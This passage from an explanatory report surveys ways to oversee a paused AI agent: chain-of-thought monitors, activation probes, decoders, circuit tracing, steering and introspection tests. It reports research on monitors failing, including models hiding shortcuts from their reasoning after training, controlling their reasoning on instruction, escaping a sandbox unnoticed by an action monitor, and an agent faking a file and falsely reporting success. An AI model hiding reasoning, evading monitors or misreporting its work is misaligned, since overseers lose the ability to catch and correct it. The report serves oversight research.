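score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

Monitors that could read the reasoning scored substantially higher than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Scores also generally rose as the reasoning got longer. Many products let the customer choose how much a model reasons, so an operator who expects to rely on the scratchpad may want to choose a higher setting before the run starts.

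*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, includes a comparison of how well monitors detect sabotage with and without seeing an agent's reasoning. The test had 263 cases, and the monitors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had to answer without any reasoning of their own. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, both caught 99% of the sabotage when they saw the agent's reasoning and actions. When they saw only the actions, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and GPT-6 Astra caught 54%.

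With the invented figures from the disk-space example, access to the reasoning would nearly double the value of a pause, from about 0.25 at a detection rate of 54% to about 0.48 at 99%. The gain would probably be smaller for a human engineer, who may not read every line as the monitor models did.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts in companies, government, academia and non-profit organisations. It concludes that written reasoning is currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of monitoring, which is enough only when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A folder deletion is hard to judge from the action alone, since the same command can be routine or disastrous.

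The report's main concern is how long today's oversight will last. It depends on features of AI systems that nobody has guaranteed, such as reasoning in readable text, and Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways those features could weaken. In a personal note alongside the report, Taylor is more positive about the present, saying that monitors can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for example through their reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) covers newer research in which monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

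### Training can remove the admissions

Developers can damage the scratchpad by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also unintentionally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

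During training, the frequency of words related to cheating fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

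If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about cheating would have thought it was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had already warned of the risk in the title of their 2025 paper.

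Training can also produce misleading reasoning without penalising admissions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that learned to take shortcuts during training. In runs that included a common training term that keeps a model's output close to the original model's, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original model's reasoning was about solving problems, so the term unintentionally favoured text that looked like it.

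An operator cannot inspect a model's training history, and the scratchpad may show no sign of it. A scratchpad from the end of Google's run would probably have looked cleaner than one from the beginning. A clean scratchpad is therefore better evidence when the developer has measured and published how often the model leaves things out.

Recent models can also leave things out when instructed to. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' inability to do this as reassuring. By September, UK AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra followed an instruction about its own reasoning text in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. These tests measure what models can do when told to, not how often they do this in ordinary use.

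OpenAI's tests without any such instruction are closer to an operator's situation, and Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's there too. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less, sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained in two sets of tests, one of which involved destructive actions. In that set, the researchers changed the task in a way that affected what Astra did, but Astra wrote a rationale that looked independent of the change. An engineer reading such a scratchpad would see a sensible argument for the destructive action but wouldn't learn what had tipped the decision.

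Astra did better than Sol in tests where the monitor saw only actions and final outputs. Part of this advantage was real, since Astra's final answers cited the added information more often in two sets of tests. OpenAI attributes several of the other gains to quirks of the tests. Astra still generally scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw everything.

### Problems solved without writing

If models have to write out hard steps, it matters how hard a step they can manage without writing. To measure this, researchers forbid written working, give the model problems of increasing difficulty, and find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This gives a no-writing time horizon, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. A ten-minute horizon means the model succeeds half the time on problems that take a skilled person ten minutes, however long the model takes.

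UK AISI began tracking this and related properties in models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

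Other estimates are broadly similar but very uncertain. In September, UK AISI had estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 31 sets of short-answer tasks, not only mathematics, and estimated 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The raw data gave two and a half hours because Astra got nearly everything right on so many of the task sets. The analysts lowered this estimate by adding ten hypothetical sets of long problems and assuming that Astra would fail them all. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 minutes on the earlier version of the test.

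These horizons are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, Astra's horizon in the same analysis is only about a minute and a half. Performance also varied widely between tasks, and on one kind of number puzzle the horizon was 15 seconds. So "40 minutes of hidden thought" would be a misleading summary. But many decisions in an agent's run are easier than any of these tasks. A person needs a few seconds to read a folder's name, guess that it holds old backups and decide to delete it, and models from well before Astra could do that much without writing out their reasoning.

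Reasoning text will probably keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without writing when they start from a base model that predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link between text prediction and monitorability, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. The difficulty is that better text prediction is also one of developers' main goals.

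Checking an agent's actions doesn't fully make up for what its scratchpad leaves out. In another UK AISI experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex operations.

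UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. OpenAI's tests support the point about long reasoning. Astra showed no sign of being able to conceal reasoning that a task required, even when instructed to, and in several tests a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions caught all or nearly all cases. A probe on the model's activations might provide information that the written reasoning leaves out.

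### Raw reasoning and summaries

Most of these experiments used the full reasoning text that the model wrote, but customers of hosted models usually see only a summary. Hao and colleagues left out closed models for this reason, so their results come from open-weight models.

A summary can also leave out warnings that appear in the raw text. As a hypothetical example, if the raw text mentions a real problem 60% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the operator would see the problem in 30% of cases. An operator who reads "Identified old backups to remove" can't tell whether the original paragraph expressed any doubt.

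The summary may also be missing. When UK AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattack tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were absent. It warned that this could undermine monitoring that depends on summaries, including what it had planned for its own evaluations. If the same happened on long coding tasks, the operator in the example above would see the warning in 6% of cases. An empty space in the reasoning panel may therefore mean either that the model wrote nothing or that it wrote a lot and the customer received none of it.

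Even raw reasoning text can be hard to read. UK AISI describes Astra's reasoning as more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models. It can generally be followed, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. There is also preliminary evidence that the text becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, when an operator is likely to pause it.

OpenAI runs automated monitoring on all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company, and its internal monitors read the full reasoning, so OpenAI may receive some warnings that never reach the operator's screen. Those warnings don't help an engineer who has to decide about a folder in the next minute, unless OpenAI's system intervenes first.

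### What a statement or a silence is worth

If the agent writes "this may be the live database, but deleting it will meet the target" in its scratchpad, the engineer should stop the agent. An agent with a harmless plan would rarely write that. The main exception is an agent that considers a bad idea and then drops it. In OpenAI's tests, some harmless runs by Sol looked suspicious to the monitor because the reasoning contained shortcuts that the model had tried and then undone. The tool log, or the pending command at an approval prompt, shows whether the agent went ahead with the idea.

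A scratchpad with no warning in it is harder to interpret. Suppose the engineer already has some doubts and puts the probability of harm at 2%, which is above the 1% at which stopping is worthwhile in the disk-space example. Suppose also that the scratchpad wrongly suggests a problem in 1% of harmless cases. The remaining question is how often it mentions a problem that is real. With invented figures of 90% for a step that needs written working and 10% for one that doesn't, the probability of harm becomes:

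| | Text mentions a problem | Text mentions no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hard step (mentions 90% of real problems) | 65% | 0.2% |
| Easy step (mentions 10% of real problems) | 17% | 1.8% |

A mention is a good reason to stop in both rows. Without a mention, the probability on the hard step falls well below 1%, so the engineer can let the agent continue. On the easy step, the probability barely changes, so an engineer who had doubts before reading should still have them. An engineer who started at 0.5% would have let the agent continue anyway, so the lack of a mention could not have changed that decision.

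The deletion in the example is an easy step. If the agent had instead needed to compare the dates and sizes of forty folders to find duplicates, it probably couldn't have done so reliably without writing. The raw reasoning should then contain the comparison, and the engineer could look for where the agent classed the large folder as a duplicate. If the comparison isn't there, and the agent didn't run a program to make it, the agent may have guessed.

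## Activations: tests of reading a model's internal state during a run

A model may make an easy decision without writing anything about it in the scratchpad, but computing the decision still produces activations. These are lists of several thousand numbers, one from each layer for every token. A probe turns the lists into a score, a decoder turns them into a paragraph of text, and circuit tracing turns them into a diagram of the internal signals behind an output. These methods require access to the model's internals, which most customers of hosted models do not have.

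### Probes

The simplest probe, a linear probe, is a weighted sum. If x is the list of activations for one token at one layer, the probe computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers run two sets of text through the model, one with the property they want to detect and one without it. They fit w and b so that the first set scores high and the second low. Then they pick a threshold, often the score that only 1% or 5% of harmless examples exceed, and treat any score above it as an alarm.

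Much of the recent work builds on a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The training data paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and used only true statements, so the probe could not succeed by separating true text from false. In role-playing scenarios, the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. Its AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random non-deceptive one, was 0.963; random guessing would give 0.5.

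An operator with a probe would see a number beside each token or tool call. The number takes almost no time to compute because the model has already produced the activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves a model. A probe can run alongside the model without delaying the response, or it can abort a request before the next token, so it can trigger a pause as well as inform the operator during one.

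In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on agent sessions. The probe is a small network that carries information forward from earlier tokens, designed to detect people using an agent to carry out cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. In new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With the probe on an extra processor and 64 people using the model at once, output slowed by 0.6%.

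The disk-space agent is not attacking anyone, so this probe would probably not flag it. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) is closer to the engineer's problem, since it trained linear probes to detect errors in tool calls. Probes on the middle layers also detected types of error absent from the training data. But a deletion command can be a well-formed call to the right tool and still delete the wrong data.

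### From a score to an alarm

Even an accurate probe can be wrong in most of its alarms if bad steps are rare. Suppose a probe has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and 1 step in 1,000 is bad. Over 100,000 steps:

- 100 steps are bad, and the probe flags 95 of them
- 99,900 steps are fine, and the probe flags 999 of them

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%.

Whether 9% is high enough to justify stopping the agent depends on the stakes. In the disk-space example, stopping is worthwhile above a 1% probability of harm, so the engineer should stop the agent after such an alarm even though it is probably false. If stopping did a fifth as much damage as the harm it prevents, the cutoff would be 20%, and the engineer should let the agent continue. The alarm could still justify a less disruptive response, such as looking inside the folder.

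False alarms also add up over a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps if the alarms are independent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

By the same formula, a 1% false alarm rate per tool call would interrupt about 45% of harmless runs at least once if each run had 59 tool calls, the median in the SWE-chat sessions. The true figure would be lower if false alarms tend to fall in the same runs. An operator who hears that a probe has a 1% false alarm rate should ask whether the rate is per token, per step or per run.

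A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm. Gao tested an agent that had read a tool result containing an attacker's instruction, and used a probe to predict whether the agent would follow it. The probe's AUROC was 0.922. The agent attempted each case ten times and obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 cases, but the probe detected none of them at a threshold intended to raise false alarms in 5% of cases. AUROC weights all pairs of good and bad examples equally, so a few harmless examples with very high scores barely lower it, but they can push the threshold above nearly all the bad examples. Gao had set a minimum of 40 bad cases, so the sample was slightly too small, but that is hard to accept as the reason the probe missed all 38.

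The choice of threshold also matters a lot in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents everyday tasks under pressures such as a broken tool or a threat from an authority. In one task, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

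The researchers replayed transcripts like this one through an open-weight model and trained probes on its activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.979. Their detection rate was 56.8% at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If a probe did equally well on harmful deletions, the formula for the value of a pause would give 0.26 at the 2% false alarm rate and 0.08 at 1%. When a missed problem is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should accept more false alarms.

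(A customer who can't see an agent's activations could use the same replay method. The probe would then measure how a second model processes the transcript, which may differ from what happened inside the agent.)

### When the input is unfamiliar

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not separate good cases from bad ones in other data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on kinds of deception absent from their training data. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and at a 1% false alarm rate they caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive responses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also found that some detectors, including versions of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, performed much worse on certain test sets with role-played characters or misleading surface features.

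Probes can also fail on prompts much longer than the ones they were trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic linear probe, which averaged the scores of all the tokens in a prompt, missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long ones, most of which contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

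Averaging explains most of the failure. Suppose each token of a 50-token attack scores 10 before σ is applied, each ordinary token scores −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. With 50 ordinary tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is about −1, so it does not. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so a probe of this type would become less sensitive to one bad command as the run went on.

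The DeepMind team's preferred fix scores windows of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest score. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Using the highest-scoring individual tokens instead can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to contain a stray high score. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

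Kramár and colleagues also recommend training on more varied data and sending uncertain cases to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the two together made fewer errors than either alone. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now uses in Gemini. The preferred probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also read only users' prompts, so these results do not directly show how well it would judge an agent's own actions.

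Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* for using separate probes for separate kinds of deception. A single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. They got the larger gain by picking the probes after seeing the results, but their experiments with synthetic data suggest that it is achievable if one knows in advance what to look for. An operator often doesn't know this. The engineer might worry about a careless deletion and miss a false claim that the agent had checked the folder.

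An operator can reduce the problem by testing a probe on sessions like their own. Gao gives the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most α:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

That gives 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. The cases must be independent, so 299 steps from the same session would not be enough. These cases also can't be used to measure the detection rate, which requires examples of things going wrong. A company that has never had an agent delete live data would have to stage examples of it.

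### Decoders that put activations into words

Decoders are more flexible than probes, which detect only what they were built to detect. One kind of decoder, an activation oracle, is a language model further trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers ran a suspect model on a prompt, copied its activations into an oracle and asked about them in ordinary language. The oracle's answers revealed the suspect model's goal and a secret word.

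The engineer could ask an oracle whether the agent was treating the folder as something in use, but the question itself suggests possible answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

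An oracle's answer may also add nothing to what the transcript shows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. A negative answer may be weak evidence that a concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't report it.

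Natural language autoencoders, the main method in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, need no question. They consist of two models. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

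where h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description that contains the right information should make h easier to rebuild. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

These descriptions have revealed things that models never wrote down. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found signs in 16% of cases that the model was treating the situation as a test. In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a deliberately misaligned model's odd behaviour. Even with the descriptions, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

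In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a test that resembles a common problem with agents. They gave a small model clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and selected the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the model's activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that it was representing the result as fake. An operator who saw that phrase next to a reported result would have good reason to look for the matching tool call. Outcomes varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

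### How often the descriptions are wrong

The same descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might correctly identify the subject but name a source the text never mentioned. In a separate replication, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of claims true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details.

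The training method does little to prevent this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined a publicly released decoder and found that the rebuilt activation depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims in its descriptions. Making one of the other claims false often didn't change the score, so training didn't penalize the error.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a description with false details can still help a monitor tell the right account from the alternatives if its true claims are the ones that distinguish them. Suppose the decoder describes the disk-space agent as "deleting an old archive from 2019, uncertain whether it is still in use". The engineer can see that the transcript never mentions 2019 and ignore that detail. The uncertainty is the useful part, but the engineer has no text to check it against.

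Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specific details, and trust claims more when they recur across several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

The amount of text the decoder must write limits how much of a run an operator could read this way. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A 30-token deletion command would require 15,000 tokens, which would take two and a half minutes at an assumed 100 tokens per second, or about five seconds if the 30 descriptions ran in parallel. A 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging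 activations over many tokens and describing the average. This helped with invented results, where the signal ran through a whole passage, but it hid signals that appeared at only one or two tokens.

Decoders have also done poorly at explaining why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Opus had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a short list of recognisable features.

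None of the tools improved the predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. So the engineer probably couldn't learn from a decoder whether the agent would still delete the folder if the folder had a different name. Renaming the folder in a copy of the session and running the agent again would be a more direct test.

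### Attribution graphs

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model got from its input to a particular output. It produces an attribution graph in which the nodes are features, such as "a number ending in 91", and the links represent estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had disagreed. Natural language descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A graph of how the model's internal features influenced its answer supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer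 more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output did.

An operator could notice this problem without a graph by comparing the 492 in the log with the 491 in the answer. The graph adds an explanation, which would help a developer who wants to stop the model from ignoring its tools.

Interpreting these graphs also takes too long for most pauses, and Anthropic notes that it requires careful work by trained researchers. In 2025 its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, though automated analysis may have shortened that since. An agent's context can be a thousand times longer. For the engineer with a nearly full server, opening the folder is thousands of times faster. The graphs are better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong.

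### Testing whether a signal affects the decision

A probe can predict a behaviour without reading its cause. If most of the risky deletions in the training data involved folders with "production" in the name, the probe may have learned to detect that word. To find out whether a signal affects what the model does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. With x as the activation and d as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1:

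- steering adds some of the direction: x′ = x + αd
- ablation removes it: x′ = x − (d · x)d

If the direction matters, either change should alter the decision, while a similar change along a random direction should not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude while it wrote a rhyming couplet. A description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output, though the control was crude.

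Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, applied this kind of test to an agent's decision to ask a question or act. They gave small models requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items. Even when only one item fitted, the models often asked which one the user meant. The overseer that labelled these questions as unnecessary was a fixed rule with access to the right answer, rather than the human the title suggests. Two people later judged samples of the episodes and agreed closely with the rule (kappas of 0.90 and 0.93).

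The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model would ask a question. The probe's predictions were almost perfect, but on one model a simple analysis of the prompt's text did nearly as well, so they did not treat this result as evidence of what caused the model to ask. They then changed the activation along the probe's direction just before the model replied. A mild push moved it to the average for episodes in which the model had acted. A strong push moved it past that average by the distance between the averages for asking and acting. The table gives the share of unnecessary questions that turned into actions.

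| Model | Strong push | Mild push | Mild push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The direction clearly influenced the decision. But the researchers tested random directions only with the mild push, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. The effect there is much smaller for four of the five models.

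A second probe tested whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In every model except Phi-4, this probe usually classified the request as clear even when the model went on to ask a question. Steering this signal had almost no effect in the two models where the researchers tried it. Pushing it further towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 questions in one model and none of 76 in the other. The probe could read information about ambiguity from the activations, but the decision to ask did not seem to depend on it.

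What an agent represents may not be enough to predict its next action. A model might represent a deletion as risky and request it anyway. An alarm can still use a signal that accompanies a behaviour without causing it, but such signals are more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, where the link may not hold.

Zavattari and colleagues also used the two probes together to correct the agent as it ran. When one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question, they steered Qwen towards acting. In three sets of 200 episodes, the number of times the overseer had to step in fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions gave slightly worse results in every set. Steering also made the model act without asking on a few more of the requests that really were ambiguous, for example 11 in about 100 instead of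 8. This side effect would matter more if the command were to delete something.

These experiments used one-line tasks and models of at most 14 billion parameters, and they covered only the 5 of 13 model families that both asked too often and sometimes acted, so the results may not carry over to a large agent in the middle of a long task.

### What activations could settle about the folder

Suppose the engineer's company runs an open-weight model and has all of these tools. The tools would help answer only some questions about the pending deletion.

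| Question | What the activations could add |
|---|---|
| Is the model treating the deletion as risky? | A probe score within a second, if someone has tested the probe on similar sessions |
| Did the model pick up a sign in the text that the folder is in use? | Possibly a mention in a decoder's description, which the engineer can check against the transcript |
| Did the folder's name cause the request? | Little from decoders so far, and perhaps an answer after hours of circuit tracing |
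| Is the folder really a backup? | Nothing beyond what the text already contains |

The agent never looked inside the folder, so activations computed from the agent's text can't show what the folder contains. Gao gives a short general proof of this limit. The probability of harm therefore stays at 0.5% whatever the probe shows.

A decoder could change the engineer's mind in the case in the second row. If the listing had included a file name that only a running database creates, the engineer might have overlooked it among hundreds of lines. The model might have represented the file name without mentioning it. If the decoder's description then referred to an active database, the engineer would go back to that line.

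A low risk score is harder to use, because the score would be low whether the deletion is safe or the model has confidently mistaken the database for old backups. An engineer who takes a low score as permission to continue is relying on the folder's name, just as the agent did.

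## Questioning the paused agent: tests of its answers and of the effect of being watched

Any operator can type "Why do you want to delete that folder?" and get a fluent answer within seconds, whereas few can read activations. How much the operator can learn from the answer depends on how the model produces it.

### Where the answer comes from

When the engineer asks a question, the model generates a reply from the context, as it would any other text, rather than looking up a stored list of the agent's reasons. The transcript already contains the folder sizes, the sentence about old backups and the deletion request, so a likely reply is "The folder appears to hold old backups that are no longer needed". A different model could write the same sentence after reading the same transcript. The reply is a plausible reconstruction of why someone might have made the request, and it may be correct.

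The model does have one source that an outside reader lacks. While it writes the answer, it draws on its own activations for all the earlier text, including the deletion command. Those activations may contain something that never reached the page, such as a doubt about the folder. An answer could therefore report more than the transcript shows. (If the harness has compacted the session in the meantime, the model may be answering from a summary, and that source may be gone.)

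To test whether answers use this source, researchers need cases where they know the truth, and one way to create such cases is to plant that truth themselves.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
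2. He told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. In some trials he added the bread activations while the model read the question and replied.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before writing the word, and then named the right concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model pushed towards bread may start writing about bread. It could then find the word in its own output, as any reader could.

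With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never claimed to detect one. Some of its answers therefore depended on its internal state, but it missed or misdescribed most of the planted concepts. Opus 4.1 was the newest model tested and is now more than a year old, so current models may do better.

Lindsey's question told the model what to look for, which an operator's question would rarely do. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with a planted concept and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

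Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent about something it did. He put a random word into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's activations for the text before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional. Adding the concept after the word did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier state.

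The model also invented an explanation of how the word had come to mind. In one example it withdrew the explanation as bizarre, and in another it stated it confidently. So an answer can draw on the model's earlier state and still give a made-up reason.

### Later tests of introspection

Follow-up experiments found that results depend heavily on training and the wording of the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a concept about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted. After that training, it gave no false alarms but missed most planted concepts. The researchers suspected that it had learned to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusals, which sharply increased detection.

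*Latent Introspection* (2026) planted the concept only while the model read an earlier part of the text, and asked about it afterwards. This is more like a pause, where the operator asks about something that has already happened. A plain question revealed almost nothing, but the model did much better when the prompt explained how it might have access to its earlier states.

| Test | Planted concepts reported | False alarms |
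|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, counting only concepts it named correctly | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| *Latent Introspection*, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| *Latent Introspection*, mechanism explained | 39.9% | About 0.8% |

A model can evidently hold information that it doesn't report when asked a plain question. If the engineer asks "Did you have any doubts about this?", the agent's "no" is weak evidence that its activations contained none.

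In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even a model that succeeds might notice only that something is unusual, without detecting a change to its activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two open-weight models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, often labelled these trials as inserted thoughts. When the researchers offered "a change to the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to its activations.

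*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection to particular features inside the model and found that a general tendency to say yes could not fully explain it. That doesn't settle the dispute, because those features could be part of the general alarm that Singh and colleagues describe.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did about as well or better. An operator can make a similar comparison after pausing an agent. If a colleague who had read the transcript would have given the same explanation, the agent's answer is no evidence that it has special knowledge of its reasons.

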